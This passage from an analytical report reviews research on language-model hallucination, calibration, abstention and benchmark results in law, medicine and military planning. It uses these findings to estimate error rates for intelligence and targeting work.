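Tests with invented names come closer to distribution shift, because such names cannot have been in the training data. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and entities by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. They tested six mid-sized open models on the whole set. The models treated the invented items as real 16% of the time when asked whether an item existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. Rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma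 3 12B. Jung and Gonen also found that invented names are a fair stand-in for rare real ones, which are harder to collect. An analyst who asks what a certain brigade is equipped with is asking the riskier kind of question, because it implies that the brigade exists.

Giving models an explicit option not to answer helps prevent confident errors. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models the names of 200 invented species and told them they could answer "NA". GPT-5 did so 97.5% of the time and the much smaller GPT-5 nano 99.5%, but the worst model invented a classification for 92% of the names. An intercepted conversation is a harder case because the names are real and the model has a partial idea of what the speakers mean.

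Longer reasoning does not reliably make models more likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on questions that have no proper answer, for reasons such as a missing premise, a false assumption or a fact that has changed since training. It found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often show signs of recognising that a question is unanswerable, then answer anyway. This suggests that part of the problem is what training rewards, which developers can change.

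### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers take confidence from the probabilities of the output tokens, ask the model to state a percentage, or sample several answers and see how far they agree. To compute calibration error they sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, and then

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

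Suppose a model extracts 1,000 statements from news reports and assigns each 90% confidence. If 900 are right, the calibration error is zero and there are 100 mistakes. The model then extracts 1,000 statements from intercepted calls, again at 90% confidence, but only 700 are right. The calibration error rises to 0.2 and mistakes triple to 300. A unit that sends only statements below 80% confidence to a human reviewer catches none of the 300, because the model gave them all 90%.

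The same rule also missed all 100 mistakes in the news reports, where calibration was perfect. To be useful for review, confidence must also differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose a second model gives 800 of the news statements a confidence of 99% and the other 200 a confidence of 54%, and is well calibrated in both groups. It also makes 100 mistakes, 8 among the 800 and 92 among the 200, so a reviewer who checks the 200 doubtful statements will see 92 of the mistakes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about models with equal accuracy, and criticizes the developers' reports it examined because none gave any calibration results.

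The usual measure of this second quality is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

On general questions, models are moderately overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changed less than their accuracy as difficulty changed. In the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, confidence averaged 34%, but the real chance of being right was under 10%. Across the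 whole lifespan task, reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored them by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and giving its true chance of being right. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

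A model's confidence can become a poor guide to its accuracy when the data shift. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines a design that saves time by searching documents only when the model seems unsure. The open model Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 questions from each of three medical sets. On two sets of standard questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.89, and searching made little difference. On specialist questions the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance. Searching would have raised accuracy on those questions from 15% to 26%, but the model's confidence was not a usable guide to when to search. Five methods of correcting the confidence scores left the AUROC at 0.51 or slightly below.

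She and colleagues repeated the test with larger models, asking each to state its confidence on 200 questions per set.

| Model | Accuracy, specialist questions | AUROC, licensing exam | AUROC, specialist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 57.5% | 0.869 | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.0% | 0.842 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.0% | 0.542 | 0.408 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 31.0% | 0.815 | 0.532 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.5% | 0.461 | 0.493 |

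All five models are Chinese, and two of them could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones even on the standard exam. The specialist questions were harder as well as less familiar, so the drop is not due to unfamiliarity alone. But military specialists also ask hard questions, and a tool that searches the files only when the model has low confidence would be a poor choice for them. She and her colleagues recommend searching every time.

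In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to intelligence processing, picking out people, organisations and places in text. They trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on about 1,000 sentences from company filings, then let it abstain on the sentences it was least sure of. On new filings, the model made errors in 34% of all sentences, but in fewer than 2% of those it was most confident about (the top 40%). On financial news, the error rate fell from 59% to between 15% and 25% when the model answered only a small share of sentences. On tweets, it made errors in about 95% of sentences, and none of the confidence measures could be used to pick out a reasonably large group that was mostly right. Commercial models would make far fewer errors, so the percentages matter less than the pattern, which is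 that abstaining helped less the more the text differed from the training data.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest why confidence stayed high. The model wrote its answers in a fixed format, so most of the tokens were brackets and labels that, once it had learned the format, it could predict almost perfectly whatever the input. These pulled the average probability of the whole answer above 0.9 even when the names were wrong. The probabilities of the name tokens alone gave a better warning of errors. A completed military template is also mostly fixed wording, so the average probability of the whole text would be a poor indicator of whether the one grid reference in it is correct.

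Training can improve calibration on unfamiliar data. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate model trained to estimate confidence on mathematics remained well calibrated on factual questions. A method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cut calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language of the questions changed. *CALIBER* (2026) also reports gains on unfamiliar question sets, but describes calibration there as still challenging. These results suggest that confidence estimates don't have to become unreliable when the data changes, though the new material was mathematics or general knowledge rather than garbled speech.

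A unit could also use its own data to test the model and set its own threshold for review, but this takes many examples. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that labelled examples from the new domain were necessary and that fewer than 50 were not enough. A model that gets 25 out of 25 right could still have a true error rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Showing that a model miscopies fewer than one grid reference in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checked references with no mistakes.

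### How errors build up

In chains like those Khlaaf described, errors accumulate even when each step is quite accurate. Five independent steps, each 98% accurate, give a correct result about 90% of the time, and 20 such steps do so 67% of the time. For five steps to give a correct result 99% of the time, each must be 99.8% accurate.

Under distribution shift, errors at different steps are unlikely to be independent, because one unfamiliar dialect can cause mistakes in transcription, translation and summary. Suppose nine calls in ten are in a familiar dialect, which each of the five steps handles with 99.5% accuracy, and the tenth is in an unfamiliar dialect, which each step handles with 84.5% accuracy. The average is still 98% per step. The whole chain gets 92% of calls right, slightly more than the 90% expected if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in the same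 calls. But it gets 57% of the unfamiliar calls wrong and only 2.5% of the familiar ones, so the average would mislead a commander who chose a target based on an unfamiliar call.

Correlated errors do more harm when the steps are supposed to check each other. Suppose three models vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and every wrong answer is unanimous. She and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled five answers to each specialist question. Qwen2.5 tended to give the same wrong answer every time. Running the same model again is therefore a weak check on an unfamiliar intercept, and it is much better to have a linguist listen to the recording.

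## Error rates in law and medicine as a guide

Most of what the military knows about how models perform on real intelligence is secret, so outsiders have to estimate error rates from other fields. Law and medicine are the best candidates. Both use dense specialist language, a mistake can lose a court case or harm a patient, and researchers have published many tests. The reported rates run from about 1% to over 90%, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions used and how researchers counted errors.

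### Legal knowledge without documents

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal court. It tested four models on questions such as who wrote the opinion, whether the court affirmed the decision below, and which earlier cases it cited. The models had no documents to consult. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time.

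Those models are long out of date, so the pattern of their errors is now more useful than the percentages. All four did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts, whose rulings attract less comment. Three of the four made far fewer errors on roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. The models were also overconfident, and GPT-4, the most accurate, was worse calibrated than two of the others.

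Essays that models wrote for the Japanese bar exam show a similar split. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent mentioned by several models, including OpenAI's older o3. About 15% of the references to laws were wrong, compared with 67% of those to precedents. Widely repeated military doctrine is more like a law in this respect, and a single intelligence report is more like an obscure precedent. All the models had lower error rates when they were given the text of the law.

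### Legal tools with retrieval

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of the companies' tools in spring 2024. They registered 202 questions in advance, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Of the 202, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption.

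People with legal expertise scored each answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
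| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

The last column, derived from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI on hallucinations mainly by leaving most questions without a full answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it had more chances to make a mistake.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it had no documents to draw on. Retrieval probably explains much of the difference, especially since Westlaw's tool seems to have run on GPT-4, but the tools also differed from plain GPT-4 in other ways.

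Retrieval does not fix every error. Most search software looks for similar text, but the authority of a legal text also depends on which court wrote it and how later courts treated it. Lexis+ AI presented one rule as valid and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool attributed a defendant's announcement to the court. Intelligence files pose the same problems, because an analyst may quote an informant's claim only to reject it, and a later report may withdraw an earlier one in different words.

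Search can also fail to find the right document. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several statements described the ruling that the passage cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. The models were cheaper and mostly recent, and ran with little or no reasoning. When the correct statement was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong one 38% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 81%. Gemini scored 88% on the ordinary version of the test, in which the correct statement was always present.

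Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a separate model, trained to assign probabilities to fixed options, chose the same one. This reduced wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. But it also raised the share of questions that people would have had to review even though the right answer was available, from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### Invented citations in court filings

A newer model can invent cases more often than an older one. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight successive versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. They counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The rate fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less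 famous ones, which may explain part of the rise.

Courts keep finding such citations. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of decisions about them. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 19 October 2026 it held 2,203, as Demir reports, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Those errors are harder to spot than invented cases because the cited authority exists. Hallucinations also appeared in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026).

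In one Kentucky case that Charlotin lists, a lawyer researched real cases, then gave them to ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. The resulting filing contained both invented and misrepresented cases.

The database cannot supply an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and got right. It also includes only problems that a court discussed. Courts have a way of catching errors because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up doubtful citations. Military targeting lacks this check because the other side does not see a target folder before the strike.

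Automatic checkers can mistake genuine citations for hallucinated ones when records are missing. Liu and colleagues gave models access to a free case database that lacked 132 of the genuine citations in their test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A military checking tool would have the same problem whenever it lacked permission to open the file containing the supporting report.

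### Medical summaries and advice

Many medical studies test whether a model can summarise notes it is given. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, defines hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor implies, and omission as the loss of information that safe care requires. These definitions measure fidelity to a text, so a summary that repeats a doctor's mistake counts as correct.

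Error rates can be low when models write clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from such notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate 3.45%. About 44% of the hallucinations were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care, or roughly one serious hallucination per 155 sentences. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found hallucinations and omissions when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits, but the errors' average potential for harm was low.

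Doctors who use such summaries complain more about missing facts than invented ones. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries built into their records system. Most of the feedback was positive, but in one summary the model had changed a patient's heart valve disease from "moderate" to "severe", a mistake that could lead to the wrong treatment. The study relied on what the doctors noticed, so it does not show how many errors they missed.

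Error rates rise when the text is full of codes. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers reports on removing blood clots from brain arteries. Four models hallucinated at rates of 23–25%, even after training on the task. Of these hallucinations, 45% put the vessel on the wrong side of the body and 31% named the wrong reopened vessel. Surgeons label these vessels with short codes such as M1, A1 and P2, and the models combined them incorrectly. Military reports are full of similar codes. These small models, which include Mistral 7B, are far weaker than those in Maven, so the types of error are more informative than the rate.

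Giving advice is harder for language models than summarizing. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested six models on treatment decisions for stroke patients. Working alone, the models hallucinated at an average rate of 33.6% and omitted information at a rate of 38.5%. Having several model agents reason through each case in a structured way cut these rates to 20.6% and 24.5%.

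Models also build on false details in the prompt. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review from July 2026, cites evidence that models write detailed responses to fabricated clinical information in up to 82% of cases. Only two of the 11 studies analyzed in the review measured hallucination.

Few results are available for recent leading models. In October 2026, *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* compared models on questions from patients with a hip disease, in English and Chinese. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest observed hallucination rate and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no hallucinations, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each model gave only 36 answers per language, and a model with no errors in 36 answers could still have a true error rate as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. No model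 made a serious safety error, though patients' questions are easier than a specialist's.

### One model, two error rates

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) split answers into factual claims and checked each one. In one test, GPT-5 answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, using passages found by keyword search. On average, 1.5% of its claims were wrong or unsupported, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim.

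Both figures describe the same answers. GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer, so if errors were independent,

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁸ ≈ 24%

The real figure was a little lower because 15 of the 30 faulty answers contained more than one bad claim. A company could advertise this system as 98.5% accurate, and a critic could say it hallucinates in one answer out of five. The rate per answer is more useful to a commander who acts on whole reports.

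Under a narrower definition, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts and not those it merely fails to support, the rate per answer drops to 10.7%. When Das and colleagues replaced keyword search with search by meaning, the broad rate rose to 36.2% but the narrow rate fell to 5.3%. The better search method therefore depends on whether an unsupported claim counts as an error. The narrow figures need some caution, because on French-language questions about civil law, the narrow rate for GPT-5 with keyword search was twice the broad one. Narrowing a definition cannot produce more errors, so the two measures must differ in some other way.

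The choice of questions matters just as much. In *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one error in 89–92% of their attempts at questions on Chinese law. The researchers kept closed questions only if six other models, most of them small, failed all four attempts. They also looked for 27 types of error anywhere in the model's work, including its reasoning and use of search tools. On average, fewer than a third of the types that could apply to a question occurred. The 90% figure is useful for finding weaknesses, but it does not show how often a lawyer would get a bad answer in ordinary work.

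### How far the comparison holds for military work

There are good reasons to think military error rates are higher. Court rulings are public, and models are trained on a great deal of text about the famous ones, yet Dahl and colleagues found that models made more errors on more obscure cases. Secret intelligence reports are more obscure than any district court ruling. Intercepted calls also lack the full sentences and standard citations of legal writing, and errors in transcribing them add to any errors in the summary.

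Error rates could be lower in military use because much staff work consists of shortening or sorting documents that the user supplies, so the model does not need to have seen the facts before. Asgari and colleagues' study of clinical notes is a better guide to such work than tests in which models answer questions about court cases from memory. Newer models may also do better, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest, but none of these studies tested that model.

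Both arguments can be right about different tasks. When a model summarises a clear, typed report, its error rate is probably closer to that of the clinical notes than to that of the legal research tools. When the model has to decide which of several conflicting reports still holds, the legal tools are the better comparison. Khlaaf's claim that generative models are often only 50% accurate is close to the result for Westlaw's tool in 2024, but it is far too pessimistic for routine summaries.

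Even a low error rate produces many errors at military scale. If a headquarters generated 100 summaries a day, each 30 sentences long, with the same hallucination rate as the clinical notes, it would send out about 44 invented statements daily. If the same share were serious, about 19 of them could affect a decision. Omissions would add to these errors, and a reader cannot spot a missing warning about a nearby school without checking the original report.

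Readers should not apply the percentages from law and medicine to military work, because they depend too much on the questions, the definition of an error and the model. Several patterns are more likely to hold, since they appear in different tests and have plausible causes. Models make more mistakes about obscure facts than about famous ones. Retrieval reduces errors without removing them, and models often choose a wrong answer when the right one is missing. The military could measure its own error rates by repeating the method of Magesh and colleagues on classified files, with questions fixed in advance and specialists checking each answer against the original reports.

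## Test results on military knowledge and planning

Several groups have published tests of language models on military material, though none used real intelligence reports. The models do well on the laws of war and the vocabulary of US doctrine, but much worse at planning from a stack of documents or dealing with contradictory reports.

### Knowledge of the rules

For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) compiled 519 multiple-choice questions from the law of war, the US rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which sets standards of conduct for service members. They tested 21 commercial and open models and listed overall accuracy for 20. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%. Newer small models such as GPT-5 Mini (94.3%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (93.1%) did no better than the top two. Even strong models scored lower on moral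 reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on clearly worded rules.

In one question, the everyday meaning of "proportionate" can mislead a model. A unit acting in self-defence sees that an opposing force intends to attack, and the model must say how much force proportionality allows. In ordinary speech, a proportionate response matches the provocation, and one of the wrong options requires such a match. Under the rules of engagement, the unit may use more force than its opponent did, as long as the nature, duration and scope of that force do not exceed what the situation requires. In the law of war, proportionality means weighing the civilian harm that planners expect from an attack against the military advantage they expect. A model that summarises a legal review has to distinguish all three meanings.

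Each sample question has three options, so lucky guesses raise the scores. If a model knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)/3

An accuracy of 95.4% then corresponds to answering 93% of the questions without guessing, and 81.1% to answering 72%. A model could also score well through test-taking skill. In all three sample questions that Johns and colleagues print, the correct option is the longest. In one question, a wrong option forbids any attack that would kill a civilian and the other gives civilians no protection, so the moderate option stands out.

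Claude, GPT and Gemini models each drafted a third of the questions, and people checked them against the source documents. The tested models missed GPT's questions most often and Gemini's least often, so the scores depend partly on which model wrote the question. West Point's military science department released some of its own human-written exam questions for MilBench, an Army test described in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024).

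GPT-5 also did well on public doctrine in the SALUTE test by Park and colleagues, but interpretation is harder for language models. In a 2025 thesis listed by Air University, Andrew Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. Some of the disagreements may be matters of opinion, but a commander who relied on either model would still often get a different reading of the enemy's aims than a human team would give.

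### Strategy in conversation

Senior officers at the US Army War College take an oral examination after their core courses. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that three faculty panels gave this examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in early 2026. The panels questioned the models by voice, using two or three questions from the official list of 12 and then unscripted follow-ups. For one question, the model had to choose a regional US command and explain how the United States should confront the gravest threat from that region. The models had no course materials.

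All four models passed. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok each averaged 3.38, and Gemini averaged 3.28. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance average or better compared with graduating students.

The models also made factual mistakes. ChatGPT described an outdated Pentagon acquisition process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini named "multidomain operations," an Army concept, as the joint operating concept, when the correct answer was the Joint Warfighting Concept. Gemini gave itself two As and an A−, while the faculty gave it two Bs and a B+. The examiners caught these errors because they knew the subject, but not every officer who asks a model for help does.

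All eight examiners knew they were grading AI, and those who often used language models tended to give lower ratings. Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the calculation counts every category grade as a separate observation, even though several came from the same conversation. The lead is still credible because every panel gave Claude top grades. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models can demonstrate strategic knowledge at the level the exam measures, but not that they have the judgement a senior officer needs.

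### Decisions with missing or conflicting information

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 136 combat scenarios based on episodes from wars since 1945, with the names removed. The models had to say what the commander should do, and each plan was scored from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops. A separate compliance score gives the share of legal constraints that the plans respected.

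Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.84 for decision quality and 92% for compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 88.5% and 85% compliance, and three large open models reached 76–82%. Three small models that ran on a laptop scored 0.17–0.22 for quality and 31–39% for compliance. They have about three or four billion parameters, far fewer than EdgeRunner's laptop model, so their scores are poor evidence of what that model can do.

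Most violations happened because the model did not detect that a legal constraint applied. Having models reason before they answered raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, but decision quality by only 0.02.

One scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Government troops with 18 tank rounds left must reopen the road to the airport. Rebels hold a six-storey building next to a maternity hospital that shelters more than 800 people. If the building collapses, it will fall on the hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a fluent plan that discussed the law at length and banned tank fire at the building. It would have satisfied a reader who checked only whether it mentioned the hospital. But the plan relied on a fake radio warning of a helicopter attack, although a dust storm had grounded the helicopters. It also told snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles,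 some of which could be in the courtyard beside the hospital.

Li and colleagues then removed or contradicted some of the information. Deleting 40% of the sentences lowered Claude's decision quality from 0.84 to 0.74, and deleting 60% lowered it to 0.52. Replacing 40% of the details with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources lowered it to 0.48. When information was missing, models often relied on simple figures such as troop numbers instead of asking for more information or choosing a cautious plan. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other.

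This behaviour is worrying because conflicting reports are normal in intelligence work. The fall in scores is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues did not give officers the same damaged scenarios. If a deletion removes the only mention of a hospital, a human planner could not take the hospital into account either.

The grading also adds uncertainty. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the plans, including their own, using checklists designed by military law experts. In a check on 27 cases, GPT and Claude each matched human experts on 25, and DeepSeek on 23. Errors of that size could easily account for the 3.5-point gap in compliance between Claude and GPT, but not for the much larger gap between them and the small models.

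### Planning from a stack of documents

Mission analysis is the step in US joint planning where staff study their orders, the intelligence and the commander's guidance, and define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this step. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the models' briefs. Scale AI, which employs three of the four researchers, did not include its own Defense Llama among the 20 models tested.

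This test included the newest models of any here, and none of them did very well. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came first with 62% of the items right. GPT-6 Astra got 53% right but made the fewest of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, about three per brief.

| What the brief had to contain | Share of requirements met, 16 main models |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion combining several facts | 49% |
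| A planning judgement that no document states | 33% |

In an automatic sorting of the failed requirements, about 60% were missing from the brief altogether, under 2% involved false or unsupported statements, and 28% could not be classified. A person who checked each sentence of a brief for truth would therefore miss most of what was wrong with it.

One scenario, a crisis in Cuba, includes a table of seven governments that have offered help. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 cited that part of the document three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners", so an officer who needed to call the embassies would have had to look up the names. Claude named all seven in another brief on the same scenario.

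The brief must also list constraints and restraints. In US joint doctrine, a constraint is something the command must do, such as holding a port, and a restraint is something it must not do, such as crossing a border, although both words mean limits in ordinary English. Models met 72% of the requirements in this part, their best result of the twelve parts, so they seem to have little trouble with these well-documented terms. They did worst on the part covering information the commander still needs before deciding, where they met 31%.

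The documents also contain traps. In one scenario, the intelligence summary attributes hostile activity to an Iranian proxy with only moderate confidence. A brief that presents this as confirmed loses points, since it can keep the commander from learning of the analyst's doubt. In the part of the brief that lists known facts, models made predefined mistakes like this one in 44% of the cases where they could have.

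That 44% may be too high, because GPT-5.6 did the grading. In a trial with four human planners, the model found a critical mistake in about 10 of 22 checks, while a majority of the planners found one in about 2 of the 22. Confusing wording explains some of the disagreement, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected 13 items before the main test. The model and the planners agreed much better on omissions.

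The 3,000-word limit caused some omissions. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's weighted score rose by 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed five models' scores by at most 0.08 and did not always improve them.

### Measuring invented facts

Unlike these tests, Justin Norman's open-source framework DoDHaluEval focuses on hallucination about defence topics. According to Naughton's *Why Defense-Specific LLM Testing is a Game-Changer for AI Safety*, it has more than 92 question templates and distinguishes seven patterns of hallucination. A template might ask for a missile's range and leave a blank for the missile's name.

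DoDHaluEval combines three automatic detectors. HHEM compares an answer with a reference text. This works for summaries, because the original report can serve as the reference, but not for questions that no trusted document answers. G-Eval has a language model grade the answer against set criteria. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of possible error, so it misses errors that a model repeats every time. Naughton's post promotes the framework but gives no results for any model, so it offers no evidence of how often models hallucinate about defence.

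### What the scores measure

| Test | Who wrote the material | Who graded the answers | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR 2025 | Language models, from public doctrine, with human checks | Answer key | None |
| War College examination | Faculty | Eight faculty members | Examiners' impressions of past students |
| WARBENCH | Researchers, from records of real wars, with a model checking facts | Three models using experts' checklists | None |
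| MA-Bench | Planning experts | One model using experts' checklists | None |

For intelligence work, the main weakness of these tests is that the text is too easy to read. Public doctrine is probably in the models' training data, so high scores on it show that models do well on familiar material. This is useful to know because staff officers need doctrine too, but it doesn't measure performance under distribution shift. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoided memorised answers by using new documents, but these are written in clear, complete sentences. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, although one of their two checks worked only on open models. None of the samples they print resembles a garbled telephone call or a radio log full of unexplained codes.

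Multiple choice also hides hallucination, because a model that would invent a rule in answer to an open question can still pick the real one when it is listed among three options. Removing the correct answer from some of the ARMOR questions and adding "none of these" as an option, as Demir did with legal questions, would make the test much more informative.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that hallucination scores lack validity unless experts help create the questions from the start. Their examples come from medicine and politics, but the argument favours MA-Bench's approach over ARMOR 2025's. Some doubt remains even with expert questions, because the four planners in the MA-Bench trial often disagreed about whether a brief met a requirement. Their agreement was 0.42, where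 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The results show that a model can answer questions about doctrine correctly and still leave out much of what experts want in a plan. They don't show how models compare with a human team, which might score 90% or 60% on the same requirements. A score of 62% on MA-Bench therefore doesn't mean that a model does 62% of a staff's work. Without a human comparison, the results support neither Khlaaf's view that the models are unfit for targeting nor the Pentagon's confidence in them.

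Suitable tests are lacking despite growing interest in testing. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that studies of language-model benchmarks rose from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025. It calls for more tests built around competitive strategy and military uses.

### What would settle the size of the gap

The most direct test would use matched pairs of reports. Specialists would take real intercepts and field reports and rewrite each one in plain prose, keeping the same facts. A model would answer the same questions about both versions, and then

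gap = error rate on originals − error rate on plain versions

This would separate the difficulty of the format from that of the subject, which no published test does. If the true error rates were 5% and 2%, about 600 reports would usually be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could also run a military-trained model and a general model on the same pairs to see whether the training narrows the gap.

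The researchers should include some questions that the report does not answer, and score a wrong answer lower than "I don't know". They should also record each model's confidence and count serious errors separately. Intelligence staff should answer the same questions with the same documents, and the graders should not know which answers came from people. Boyce and colleagues suggest the same change to grading for the War College examination.

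The reports would have to stay secret, for security and because published test material can end up in training data. The military could still publish the error rates and the exact model versions. Comparing models with human planners would take longer, since Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a team needs a week or more to write one brief. Two teams for each of the ten MA-Bench scenarios would need at least 20 team-weeks in total, which the Pentagon could easily staff.

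## Coordinates, distances and other numbers

Wrong grid references are hard to spot, and language models can get numbers wrong in ways a calculator would not. Ordinary software can do most of the arithmetic, but it will still give a wrong answer if the model passes it the wrong number.

### How a model splits up a number

Language models receive numbers as tokens rather than as quantities, and developers split numbers into tokens differently. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. It also reports strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 uses a similar scheme and that Gemini 2.5 treats every digit as a separate token. Llama 3, the basis of Defense Llama, has multi-digit tokens, according to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026).

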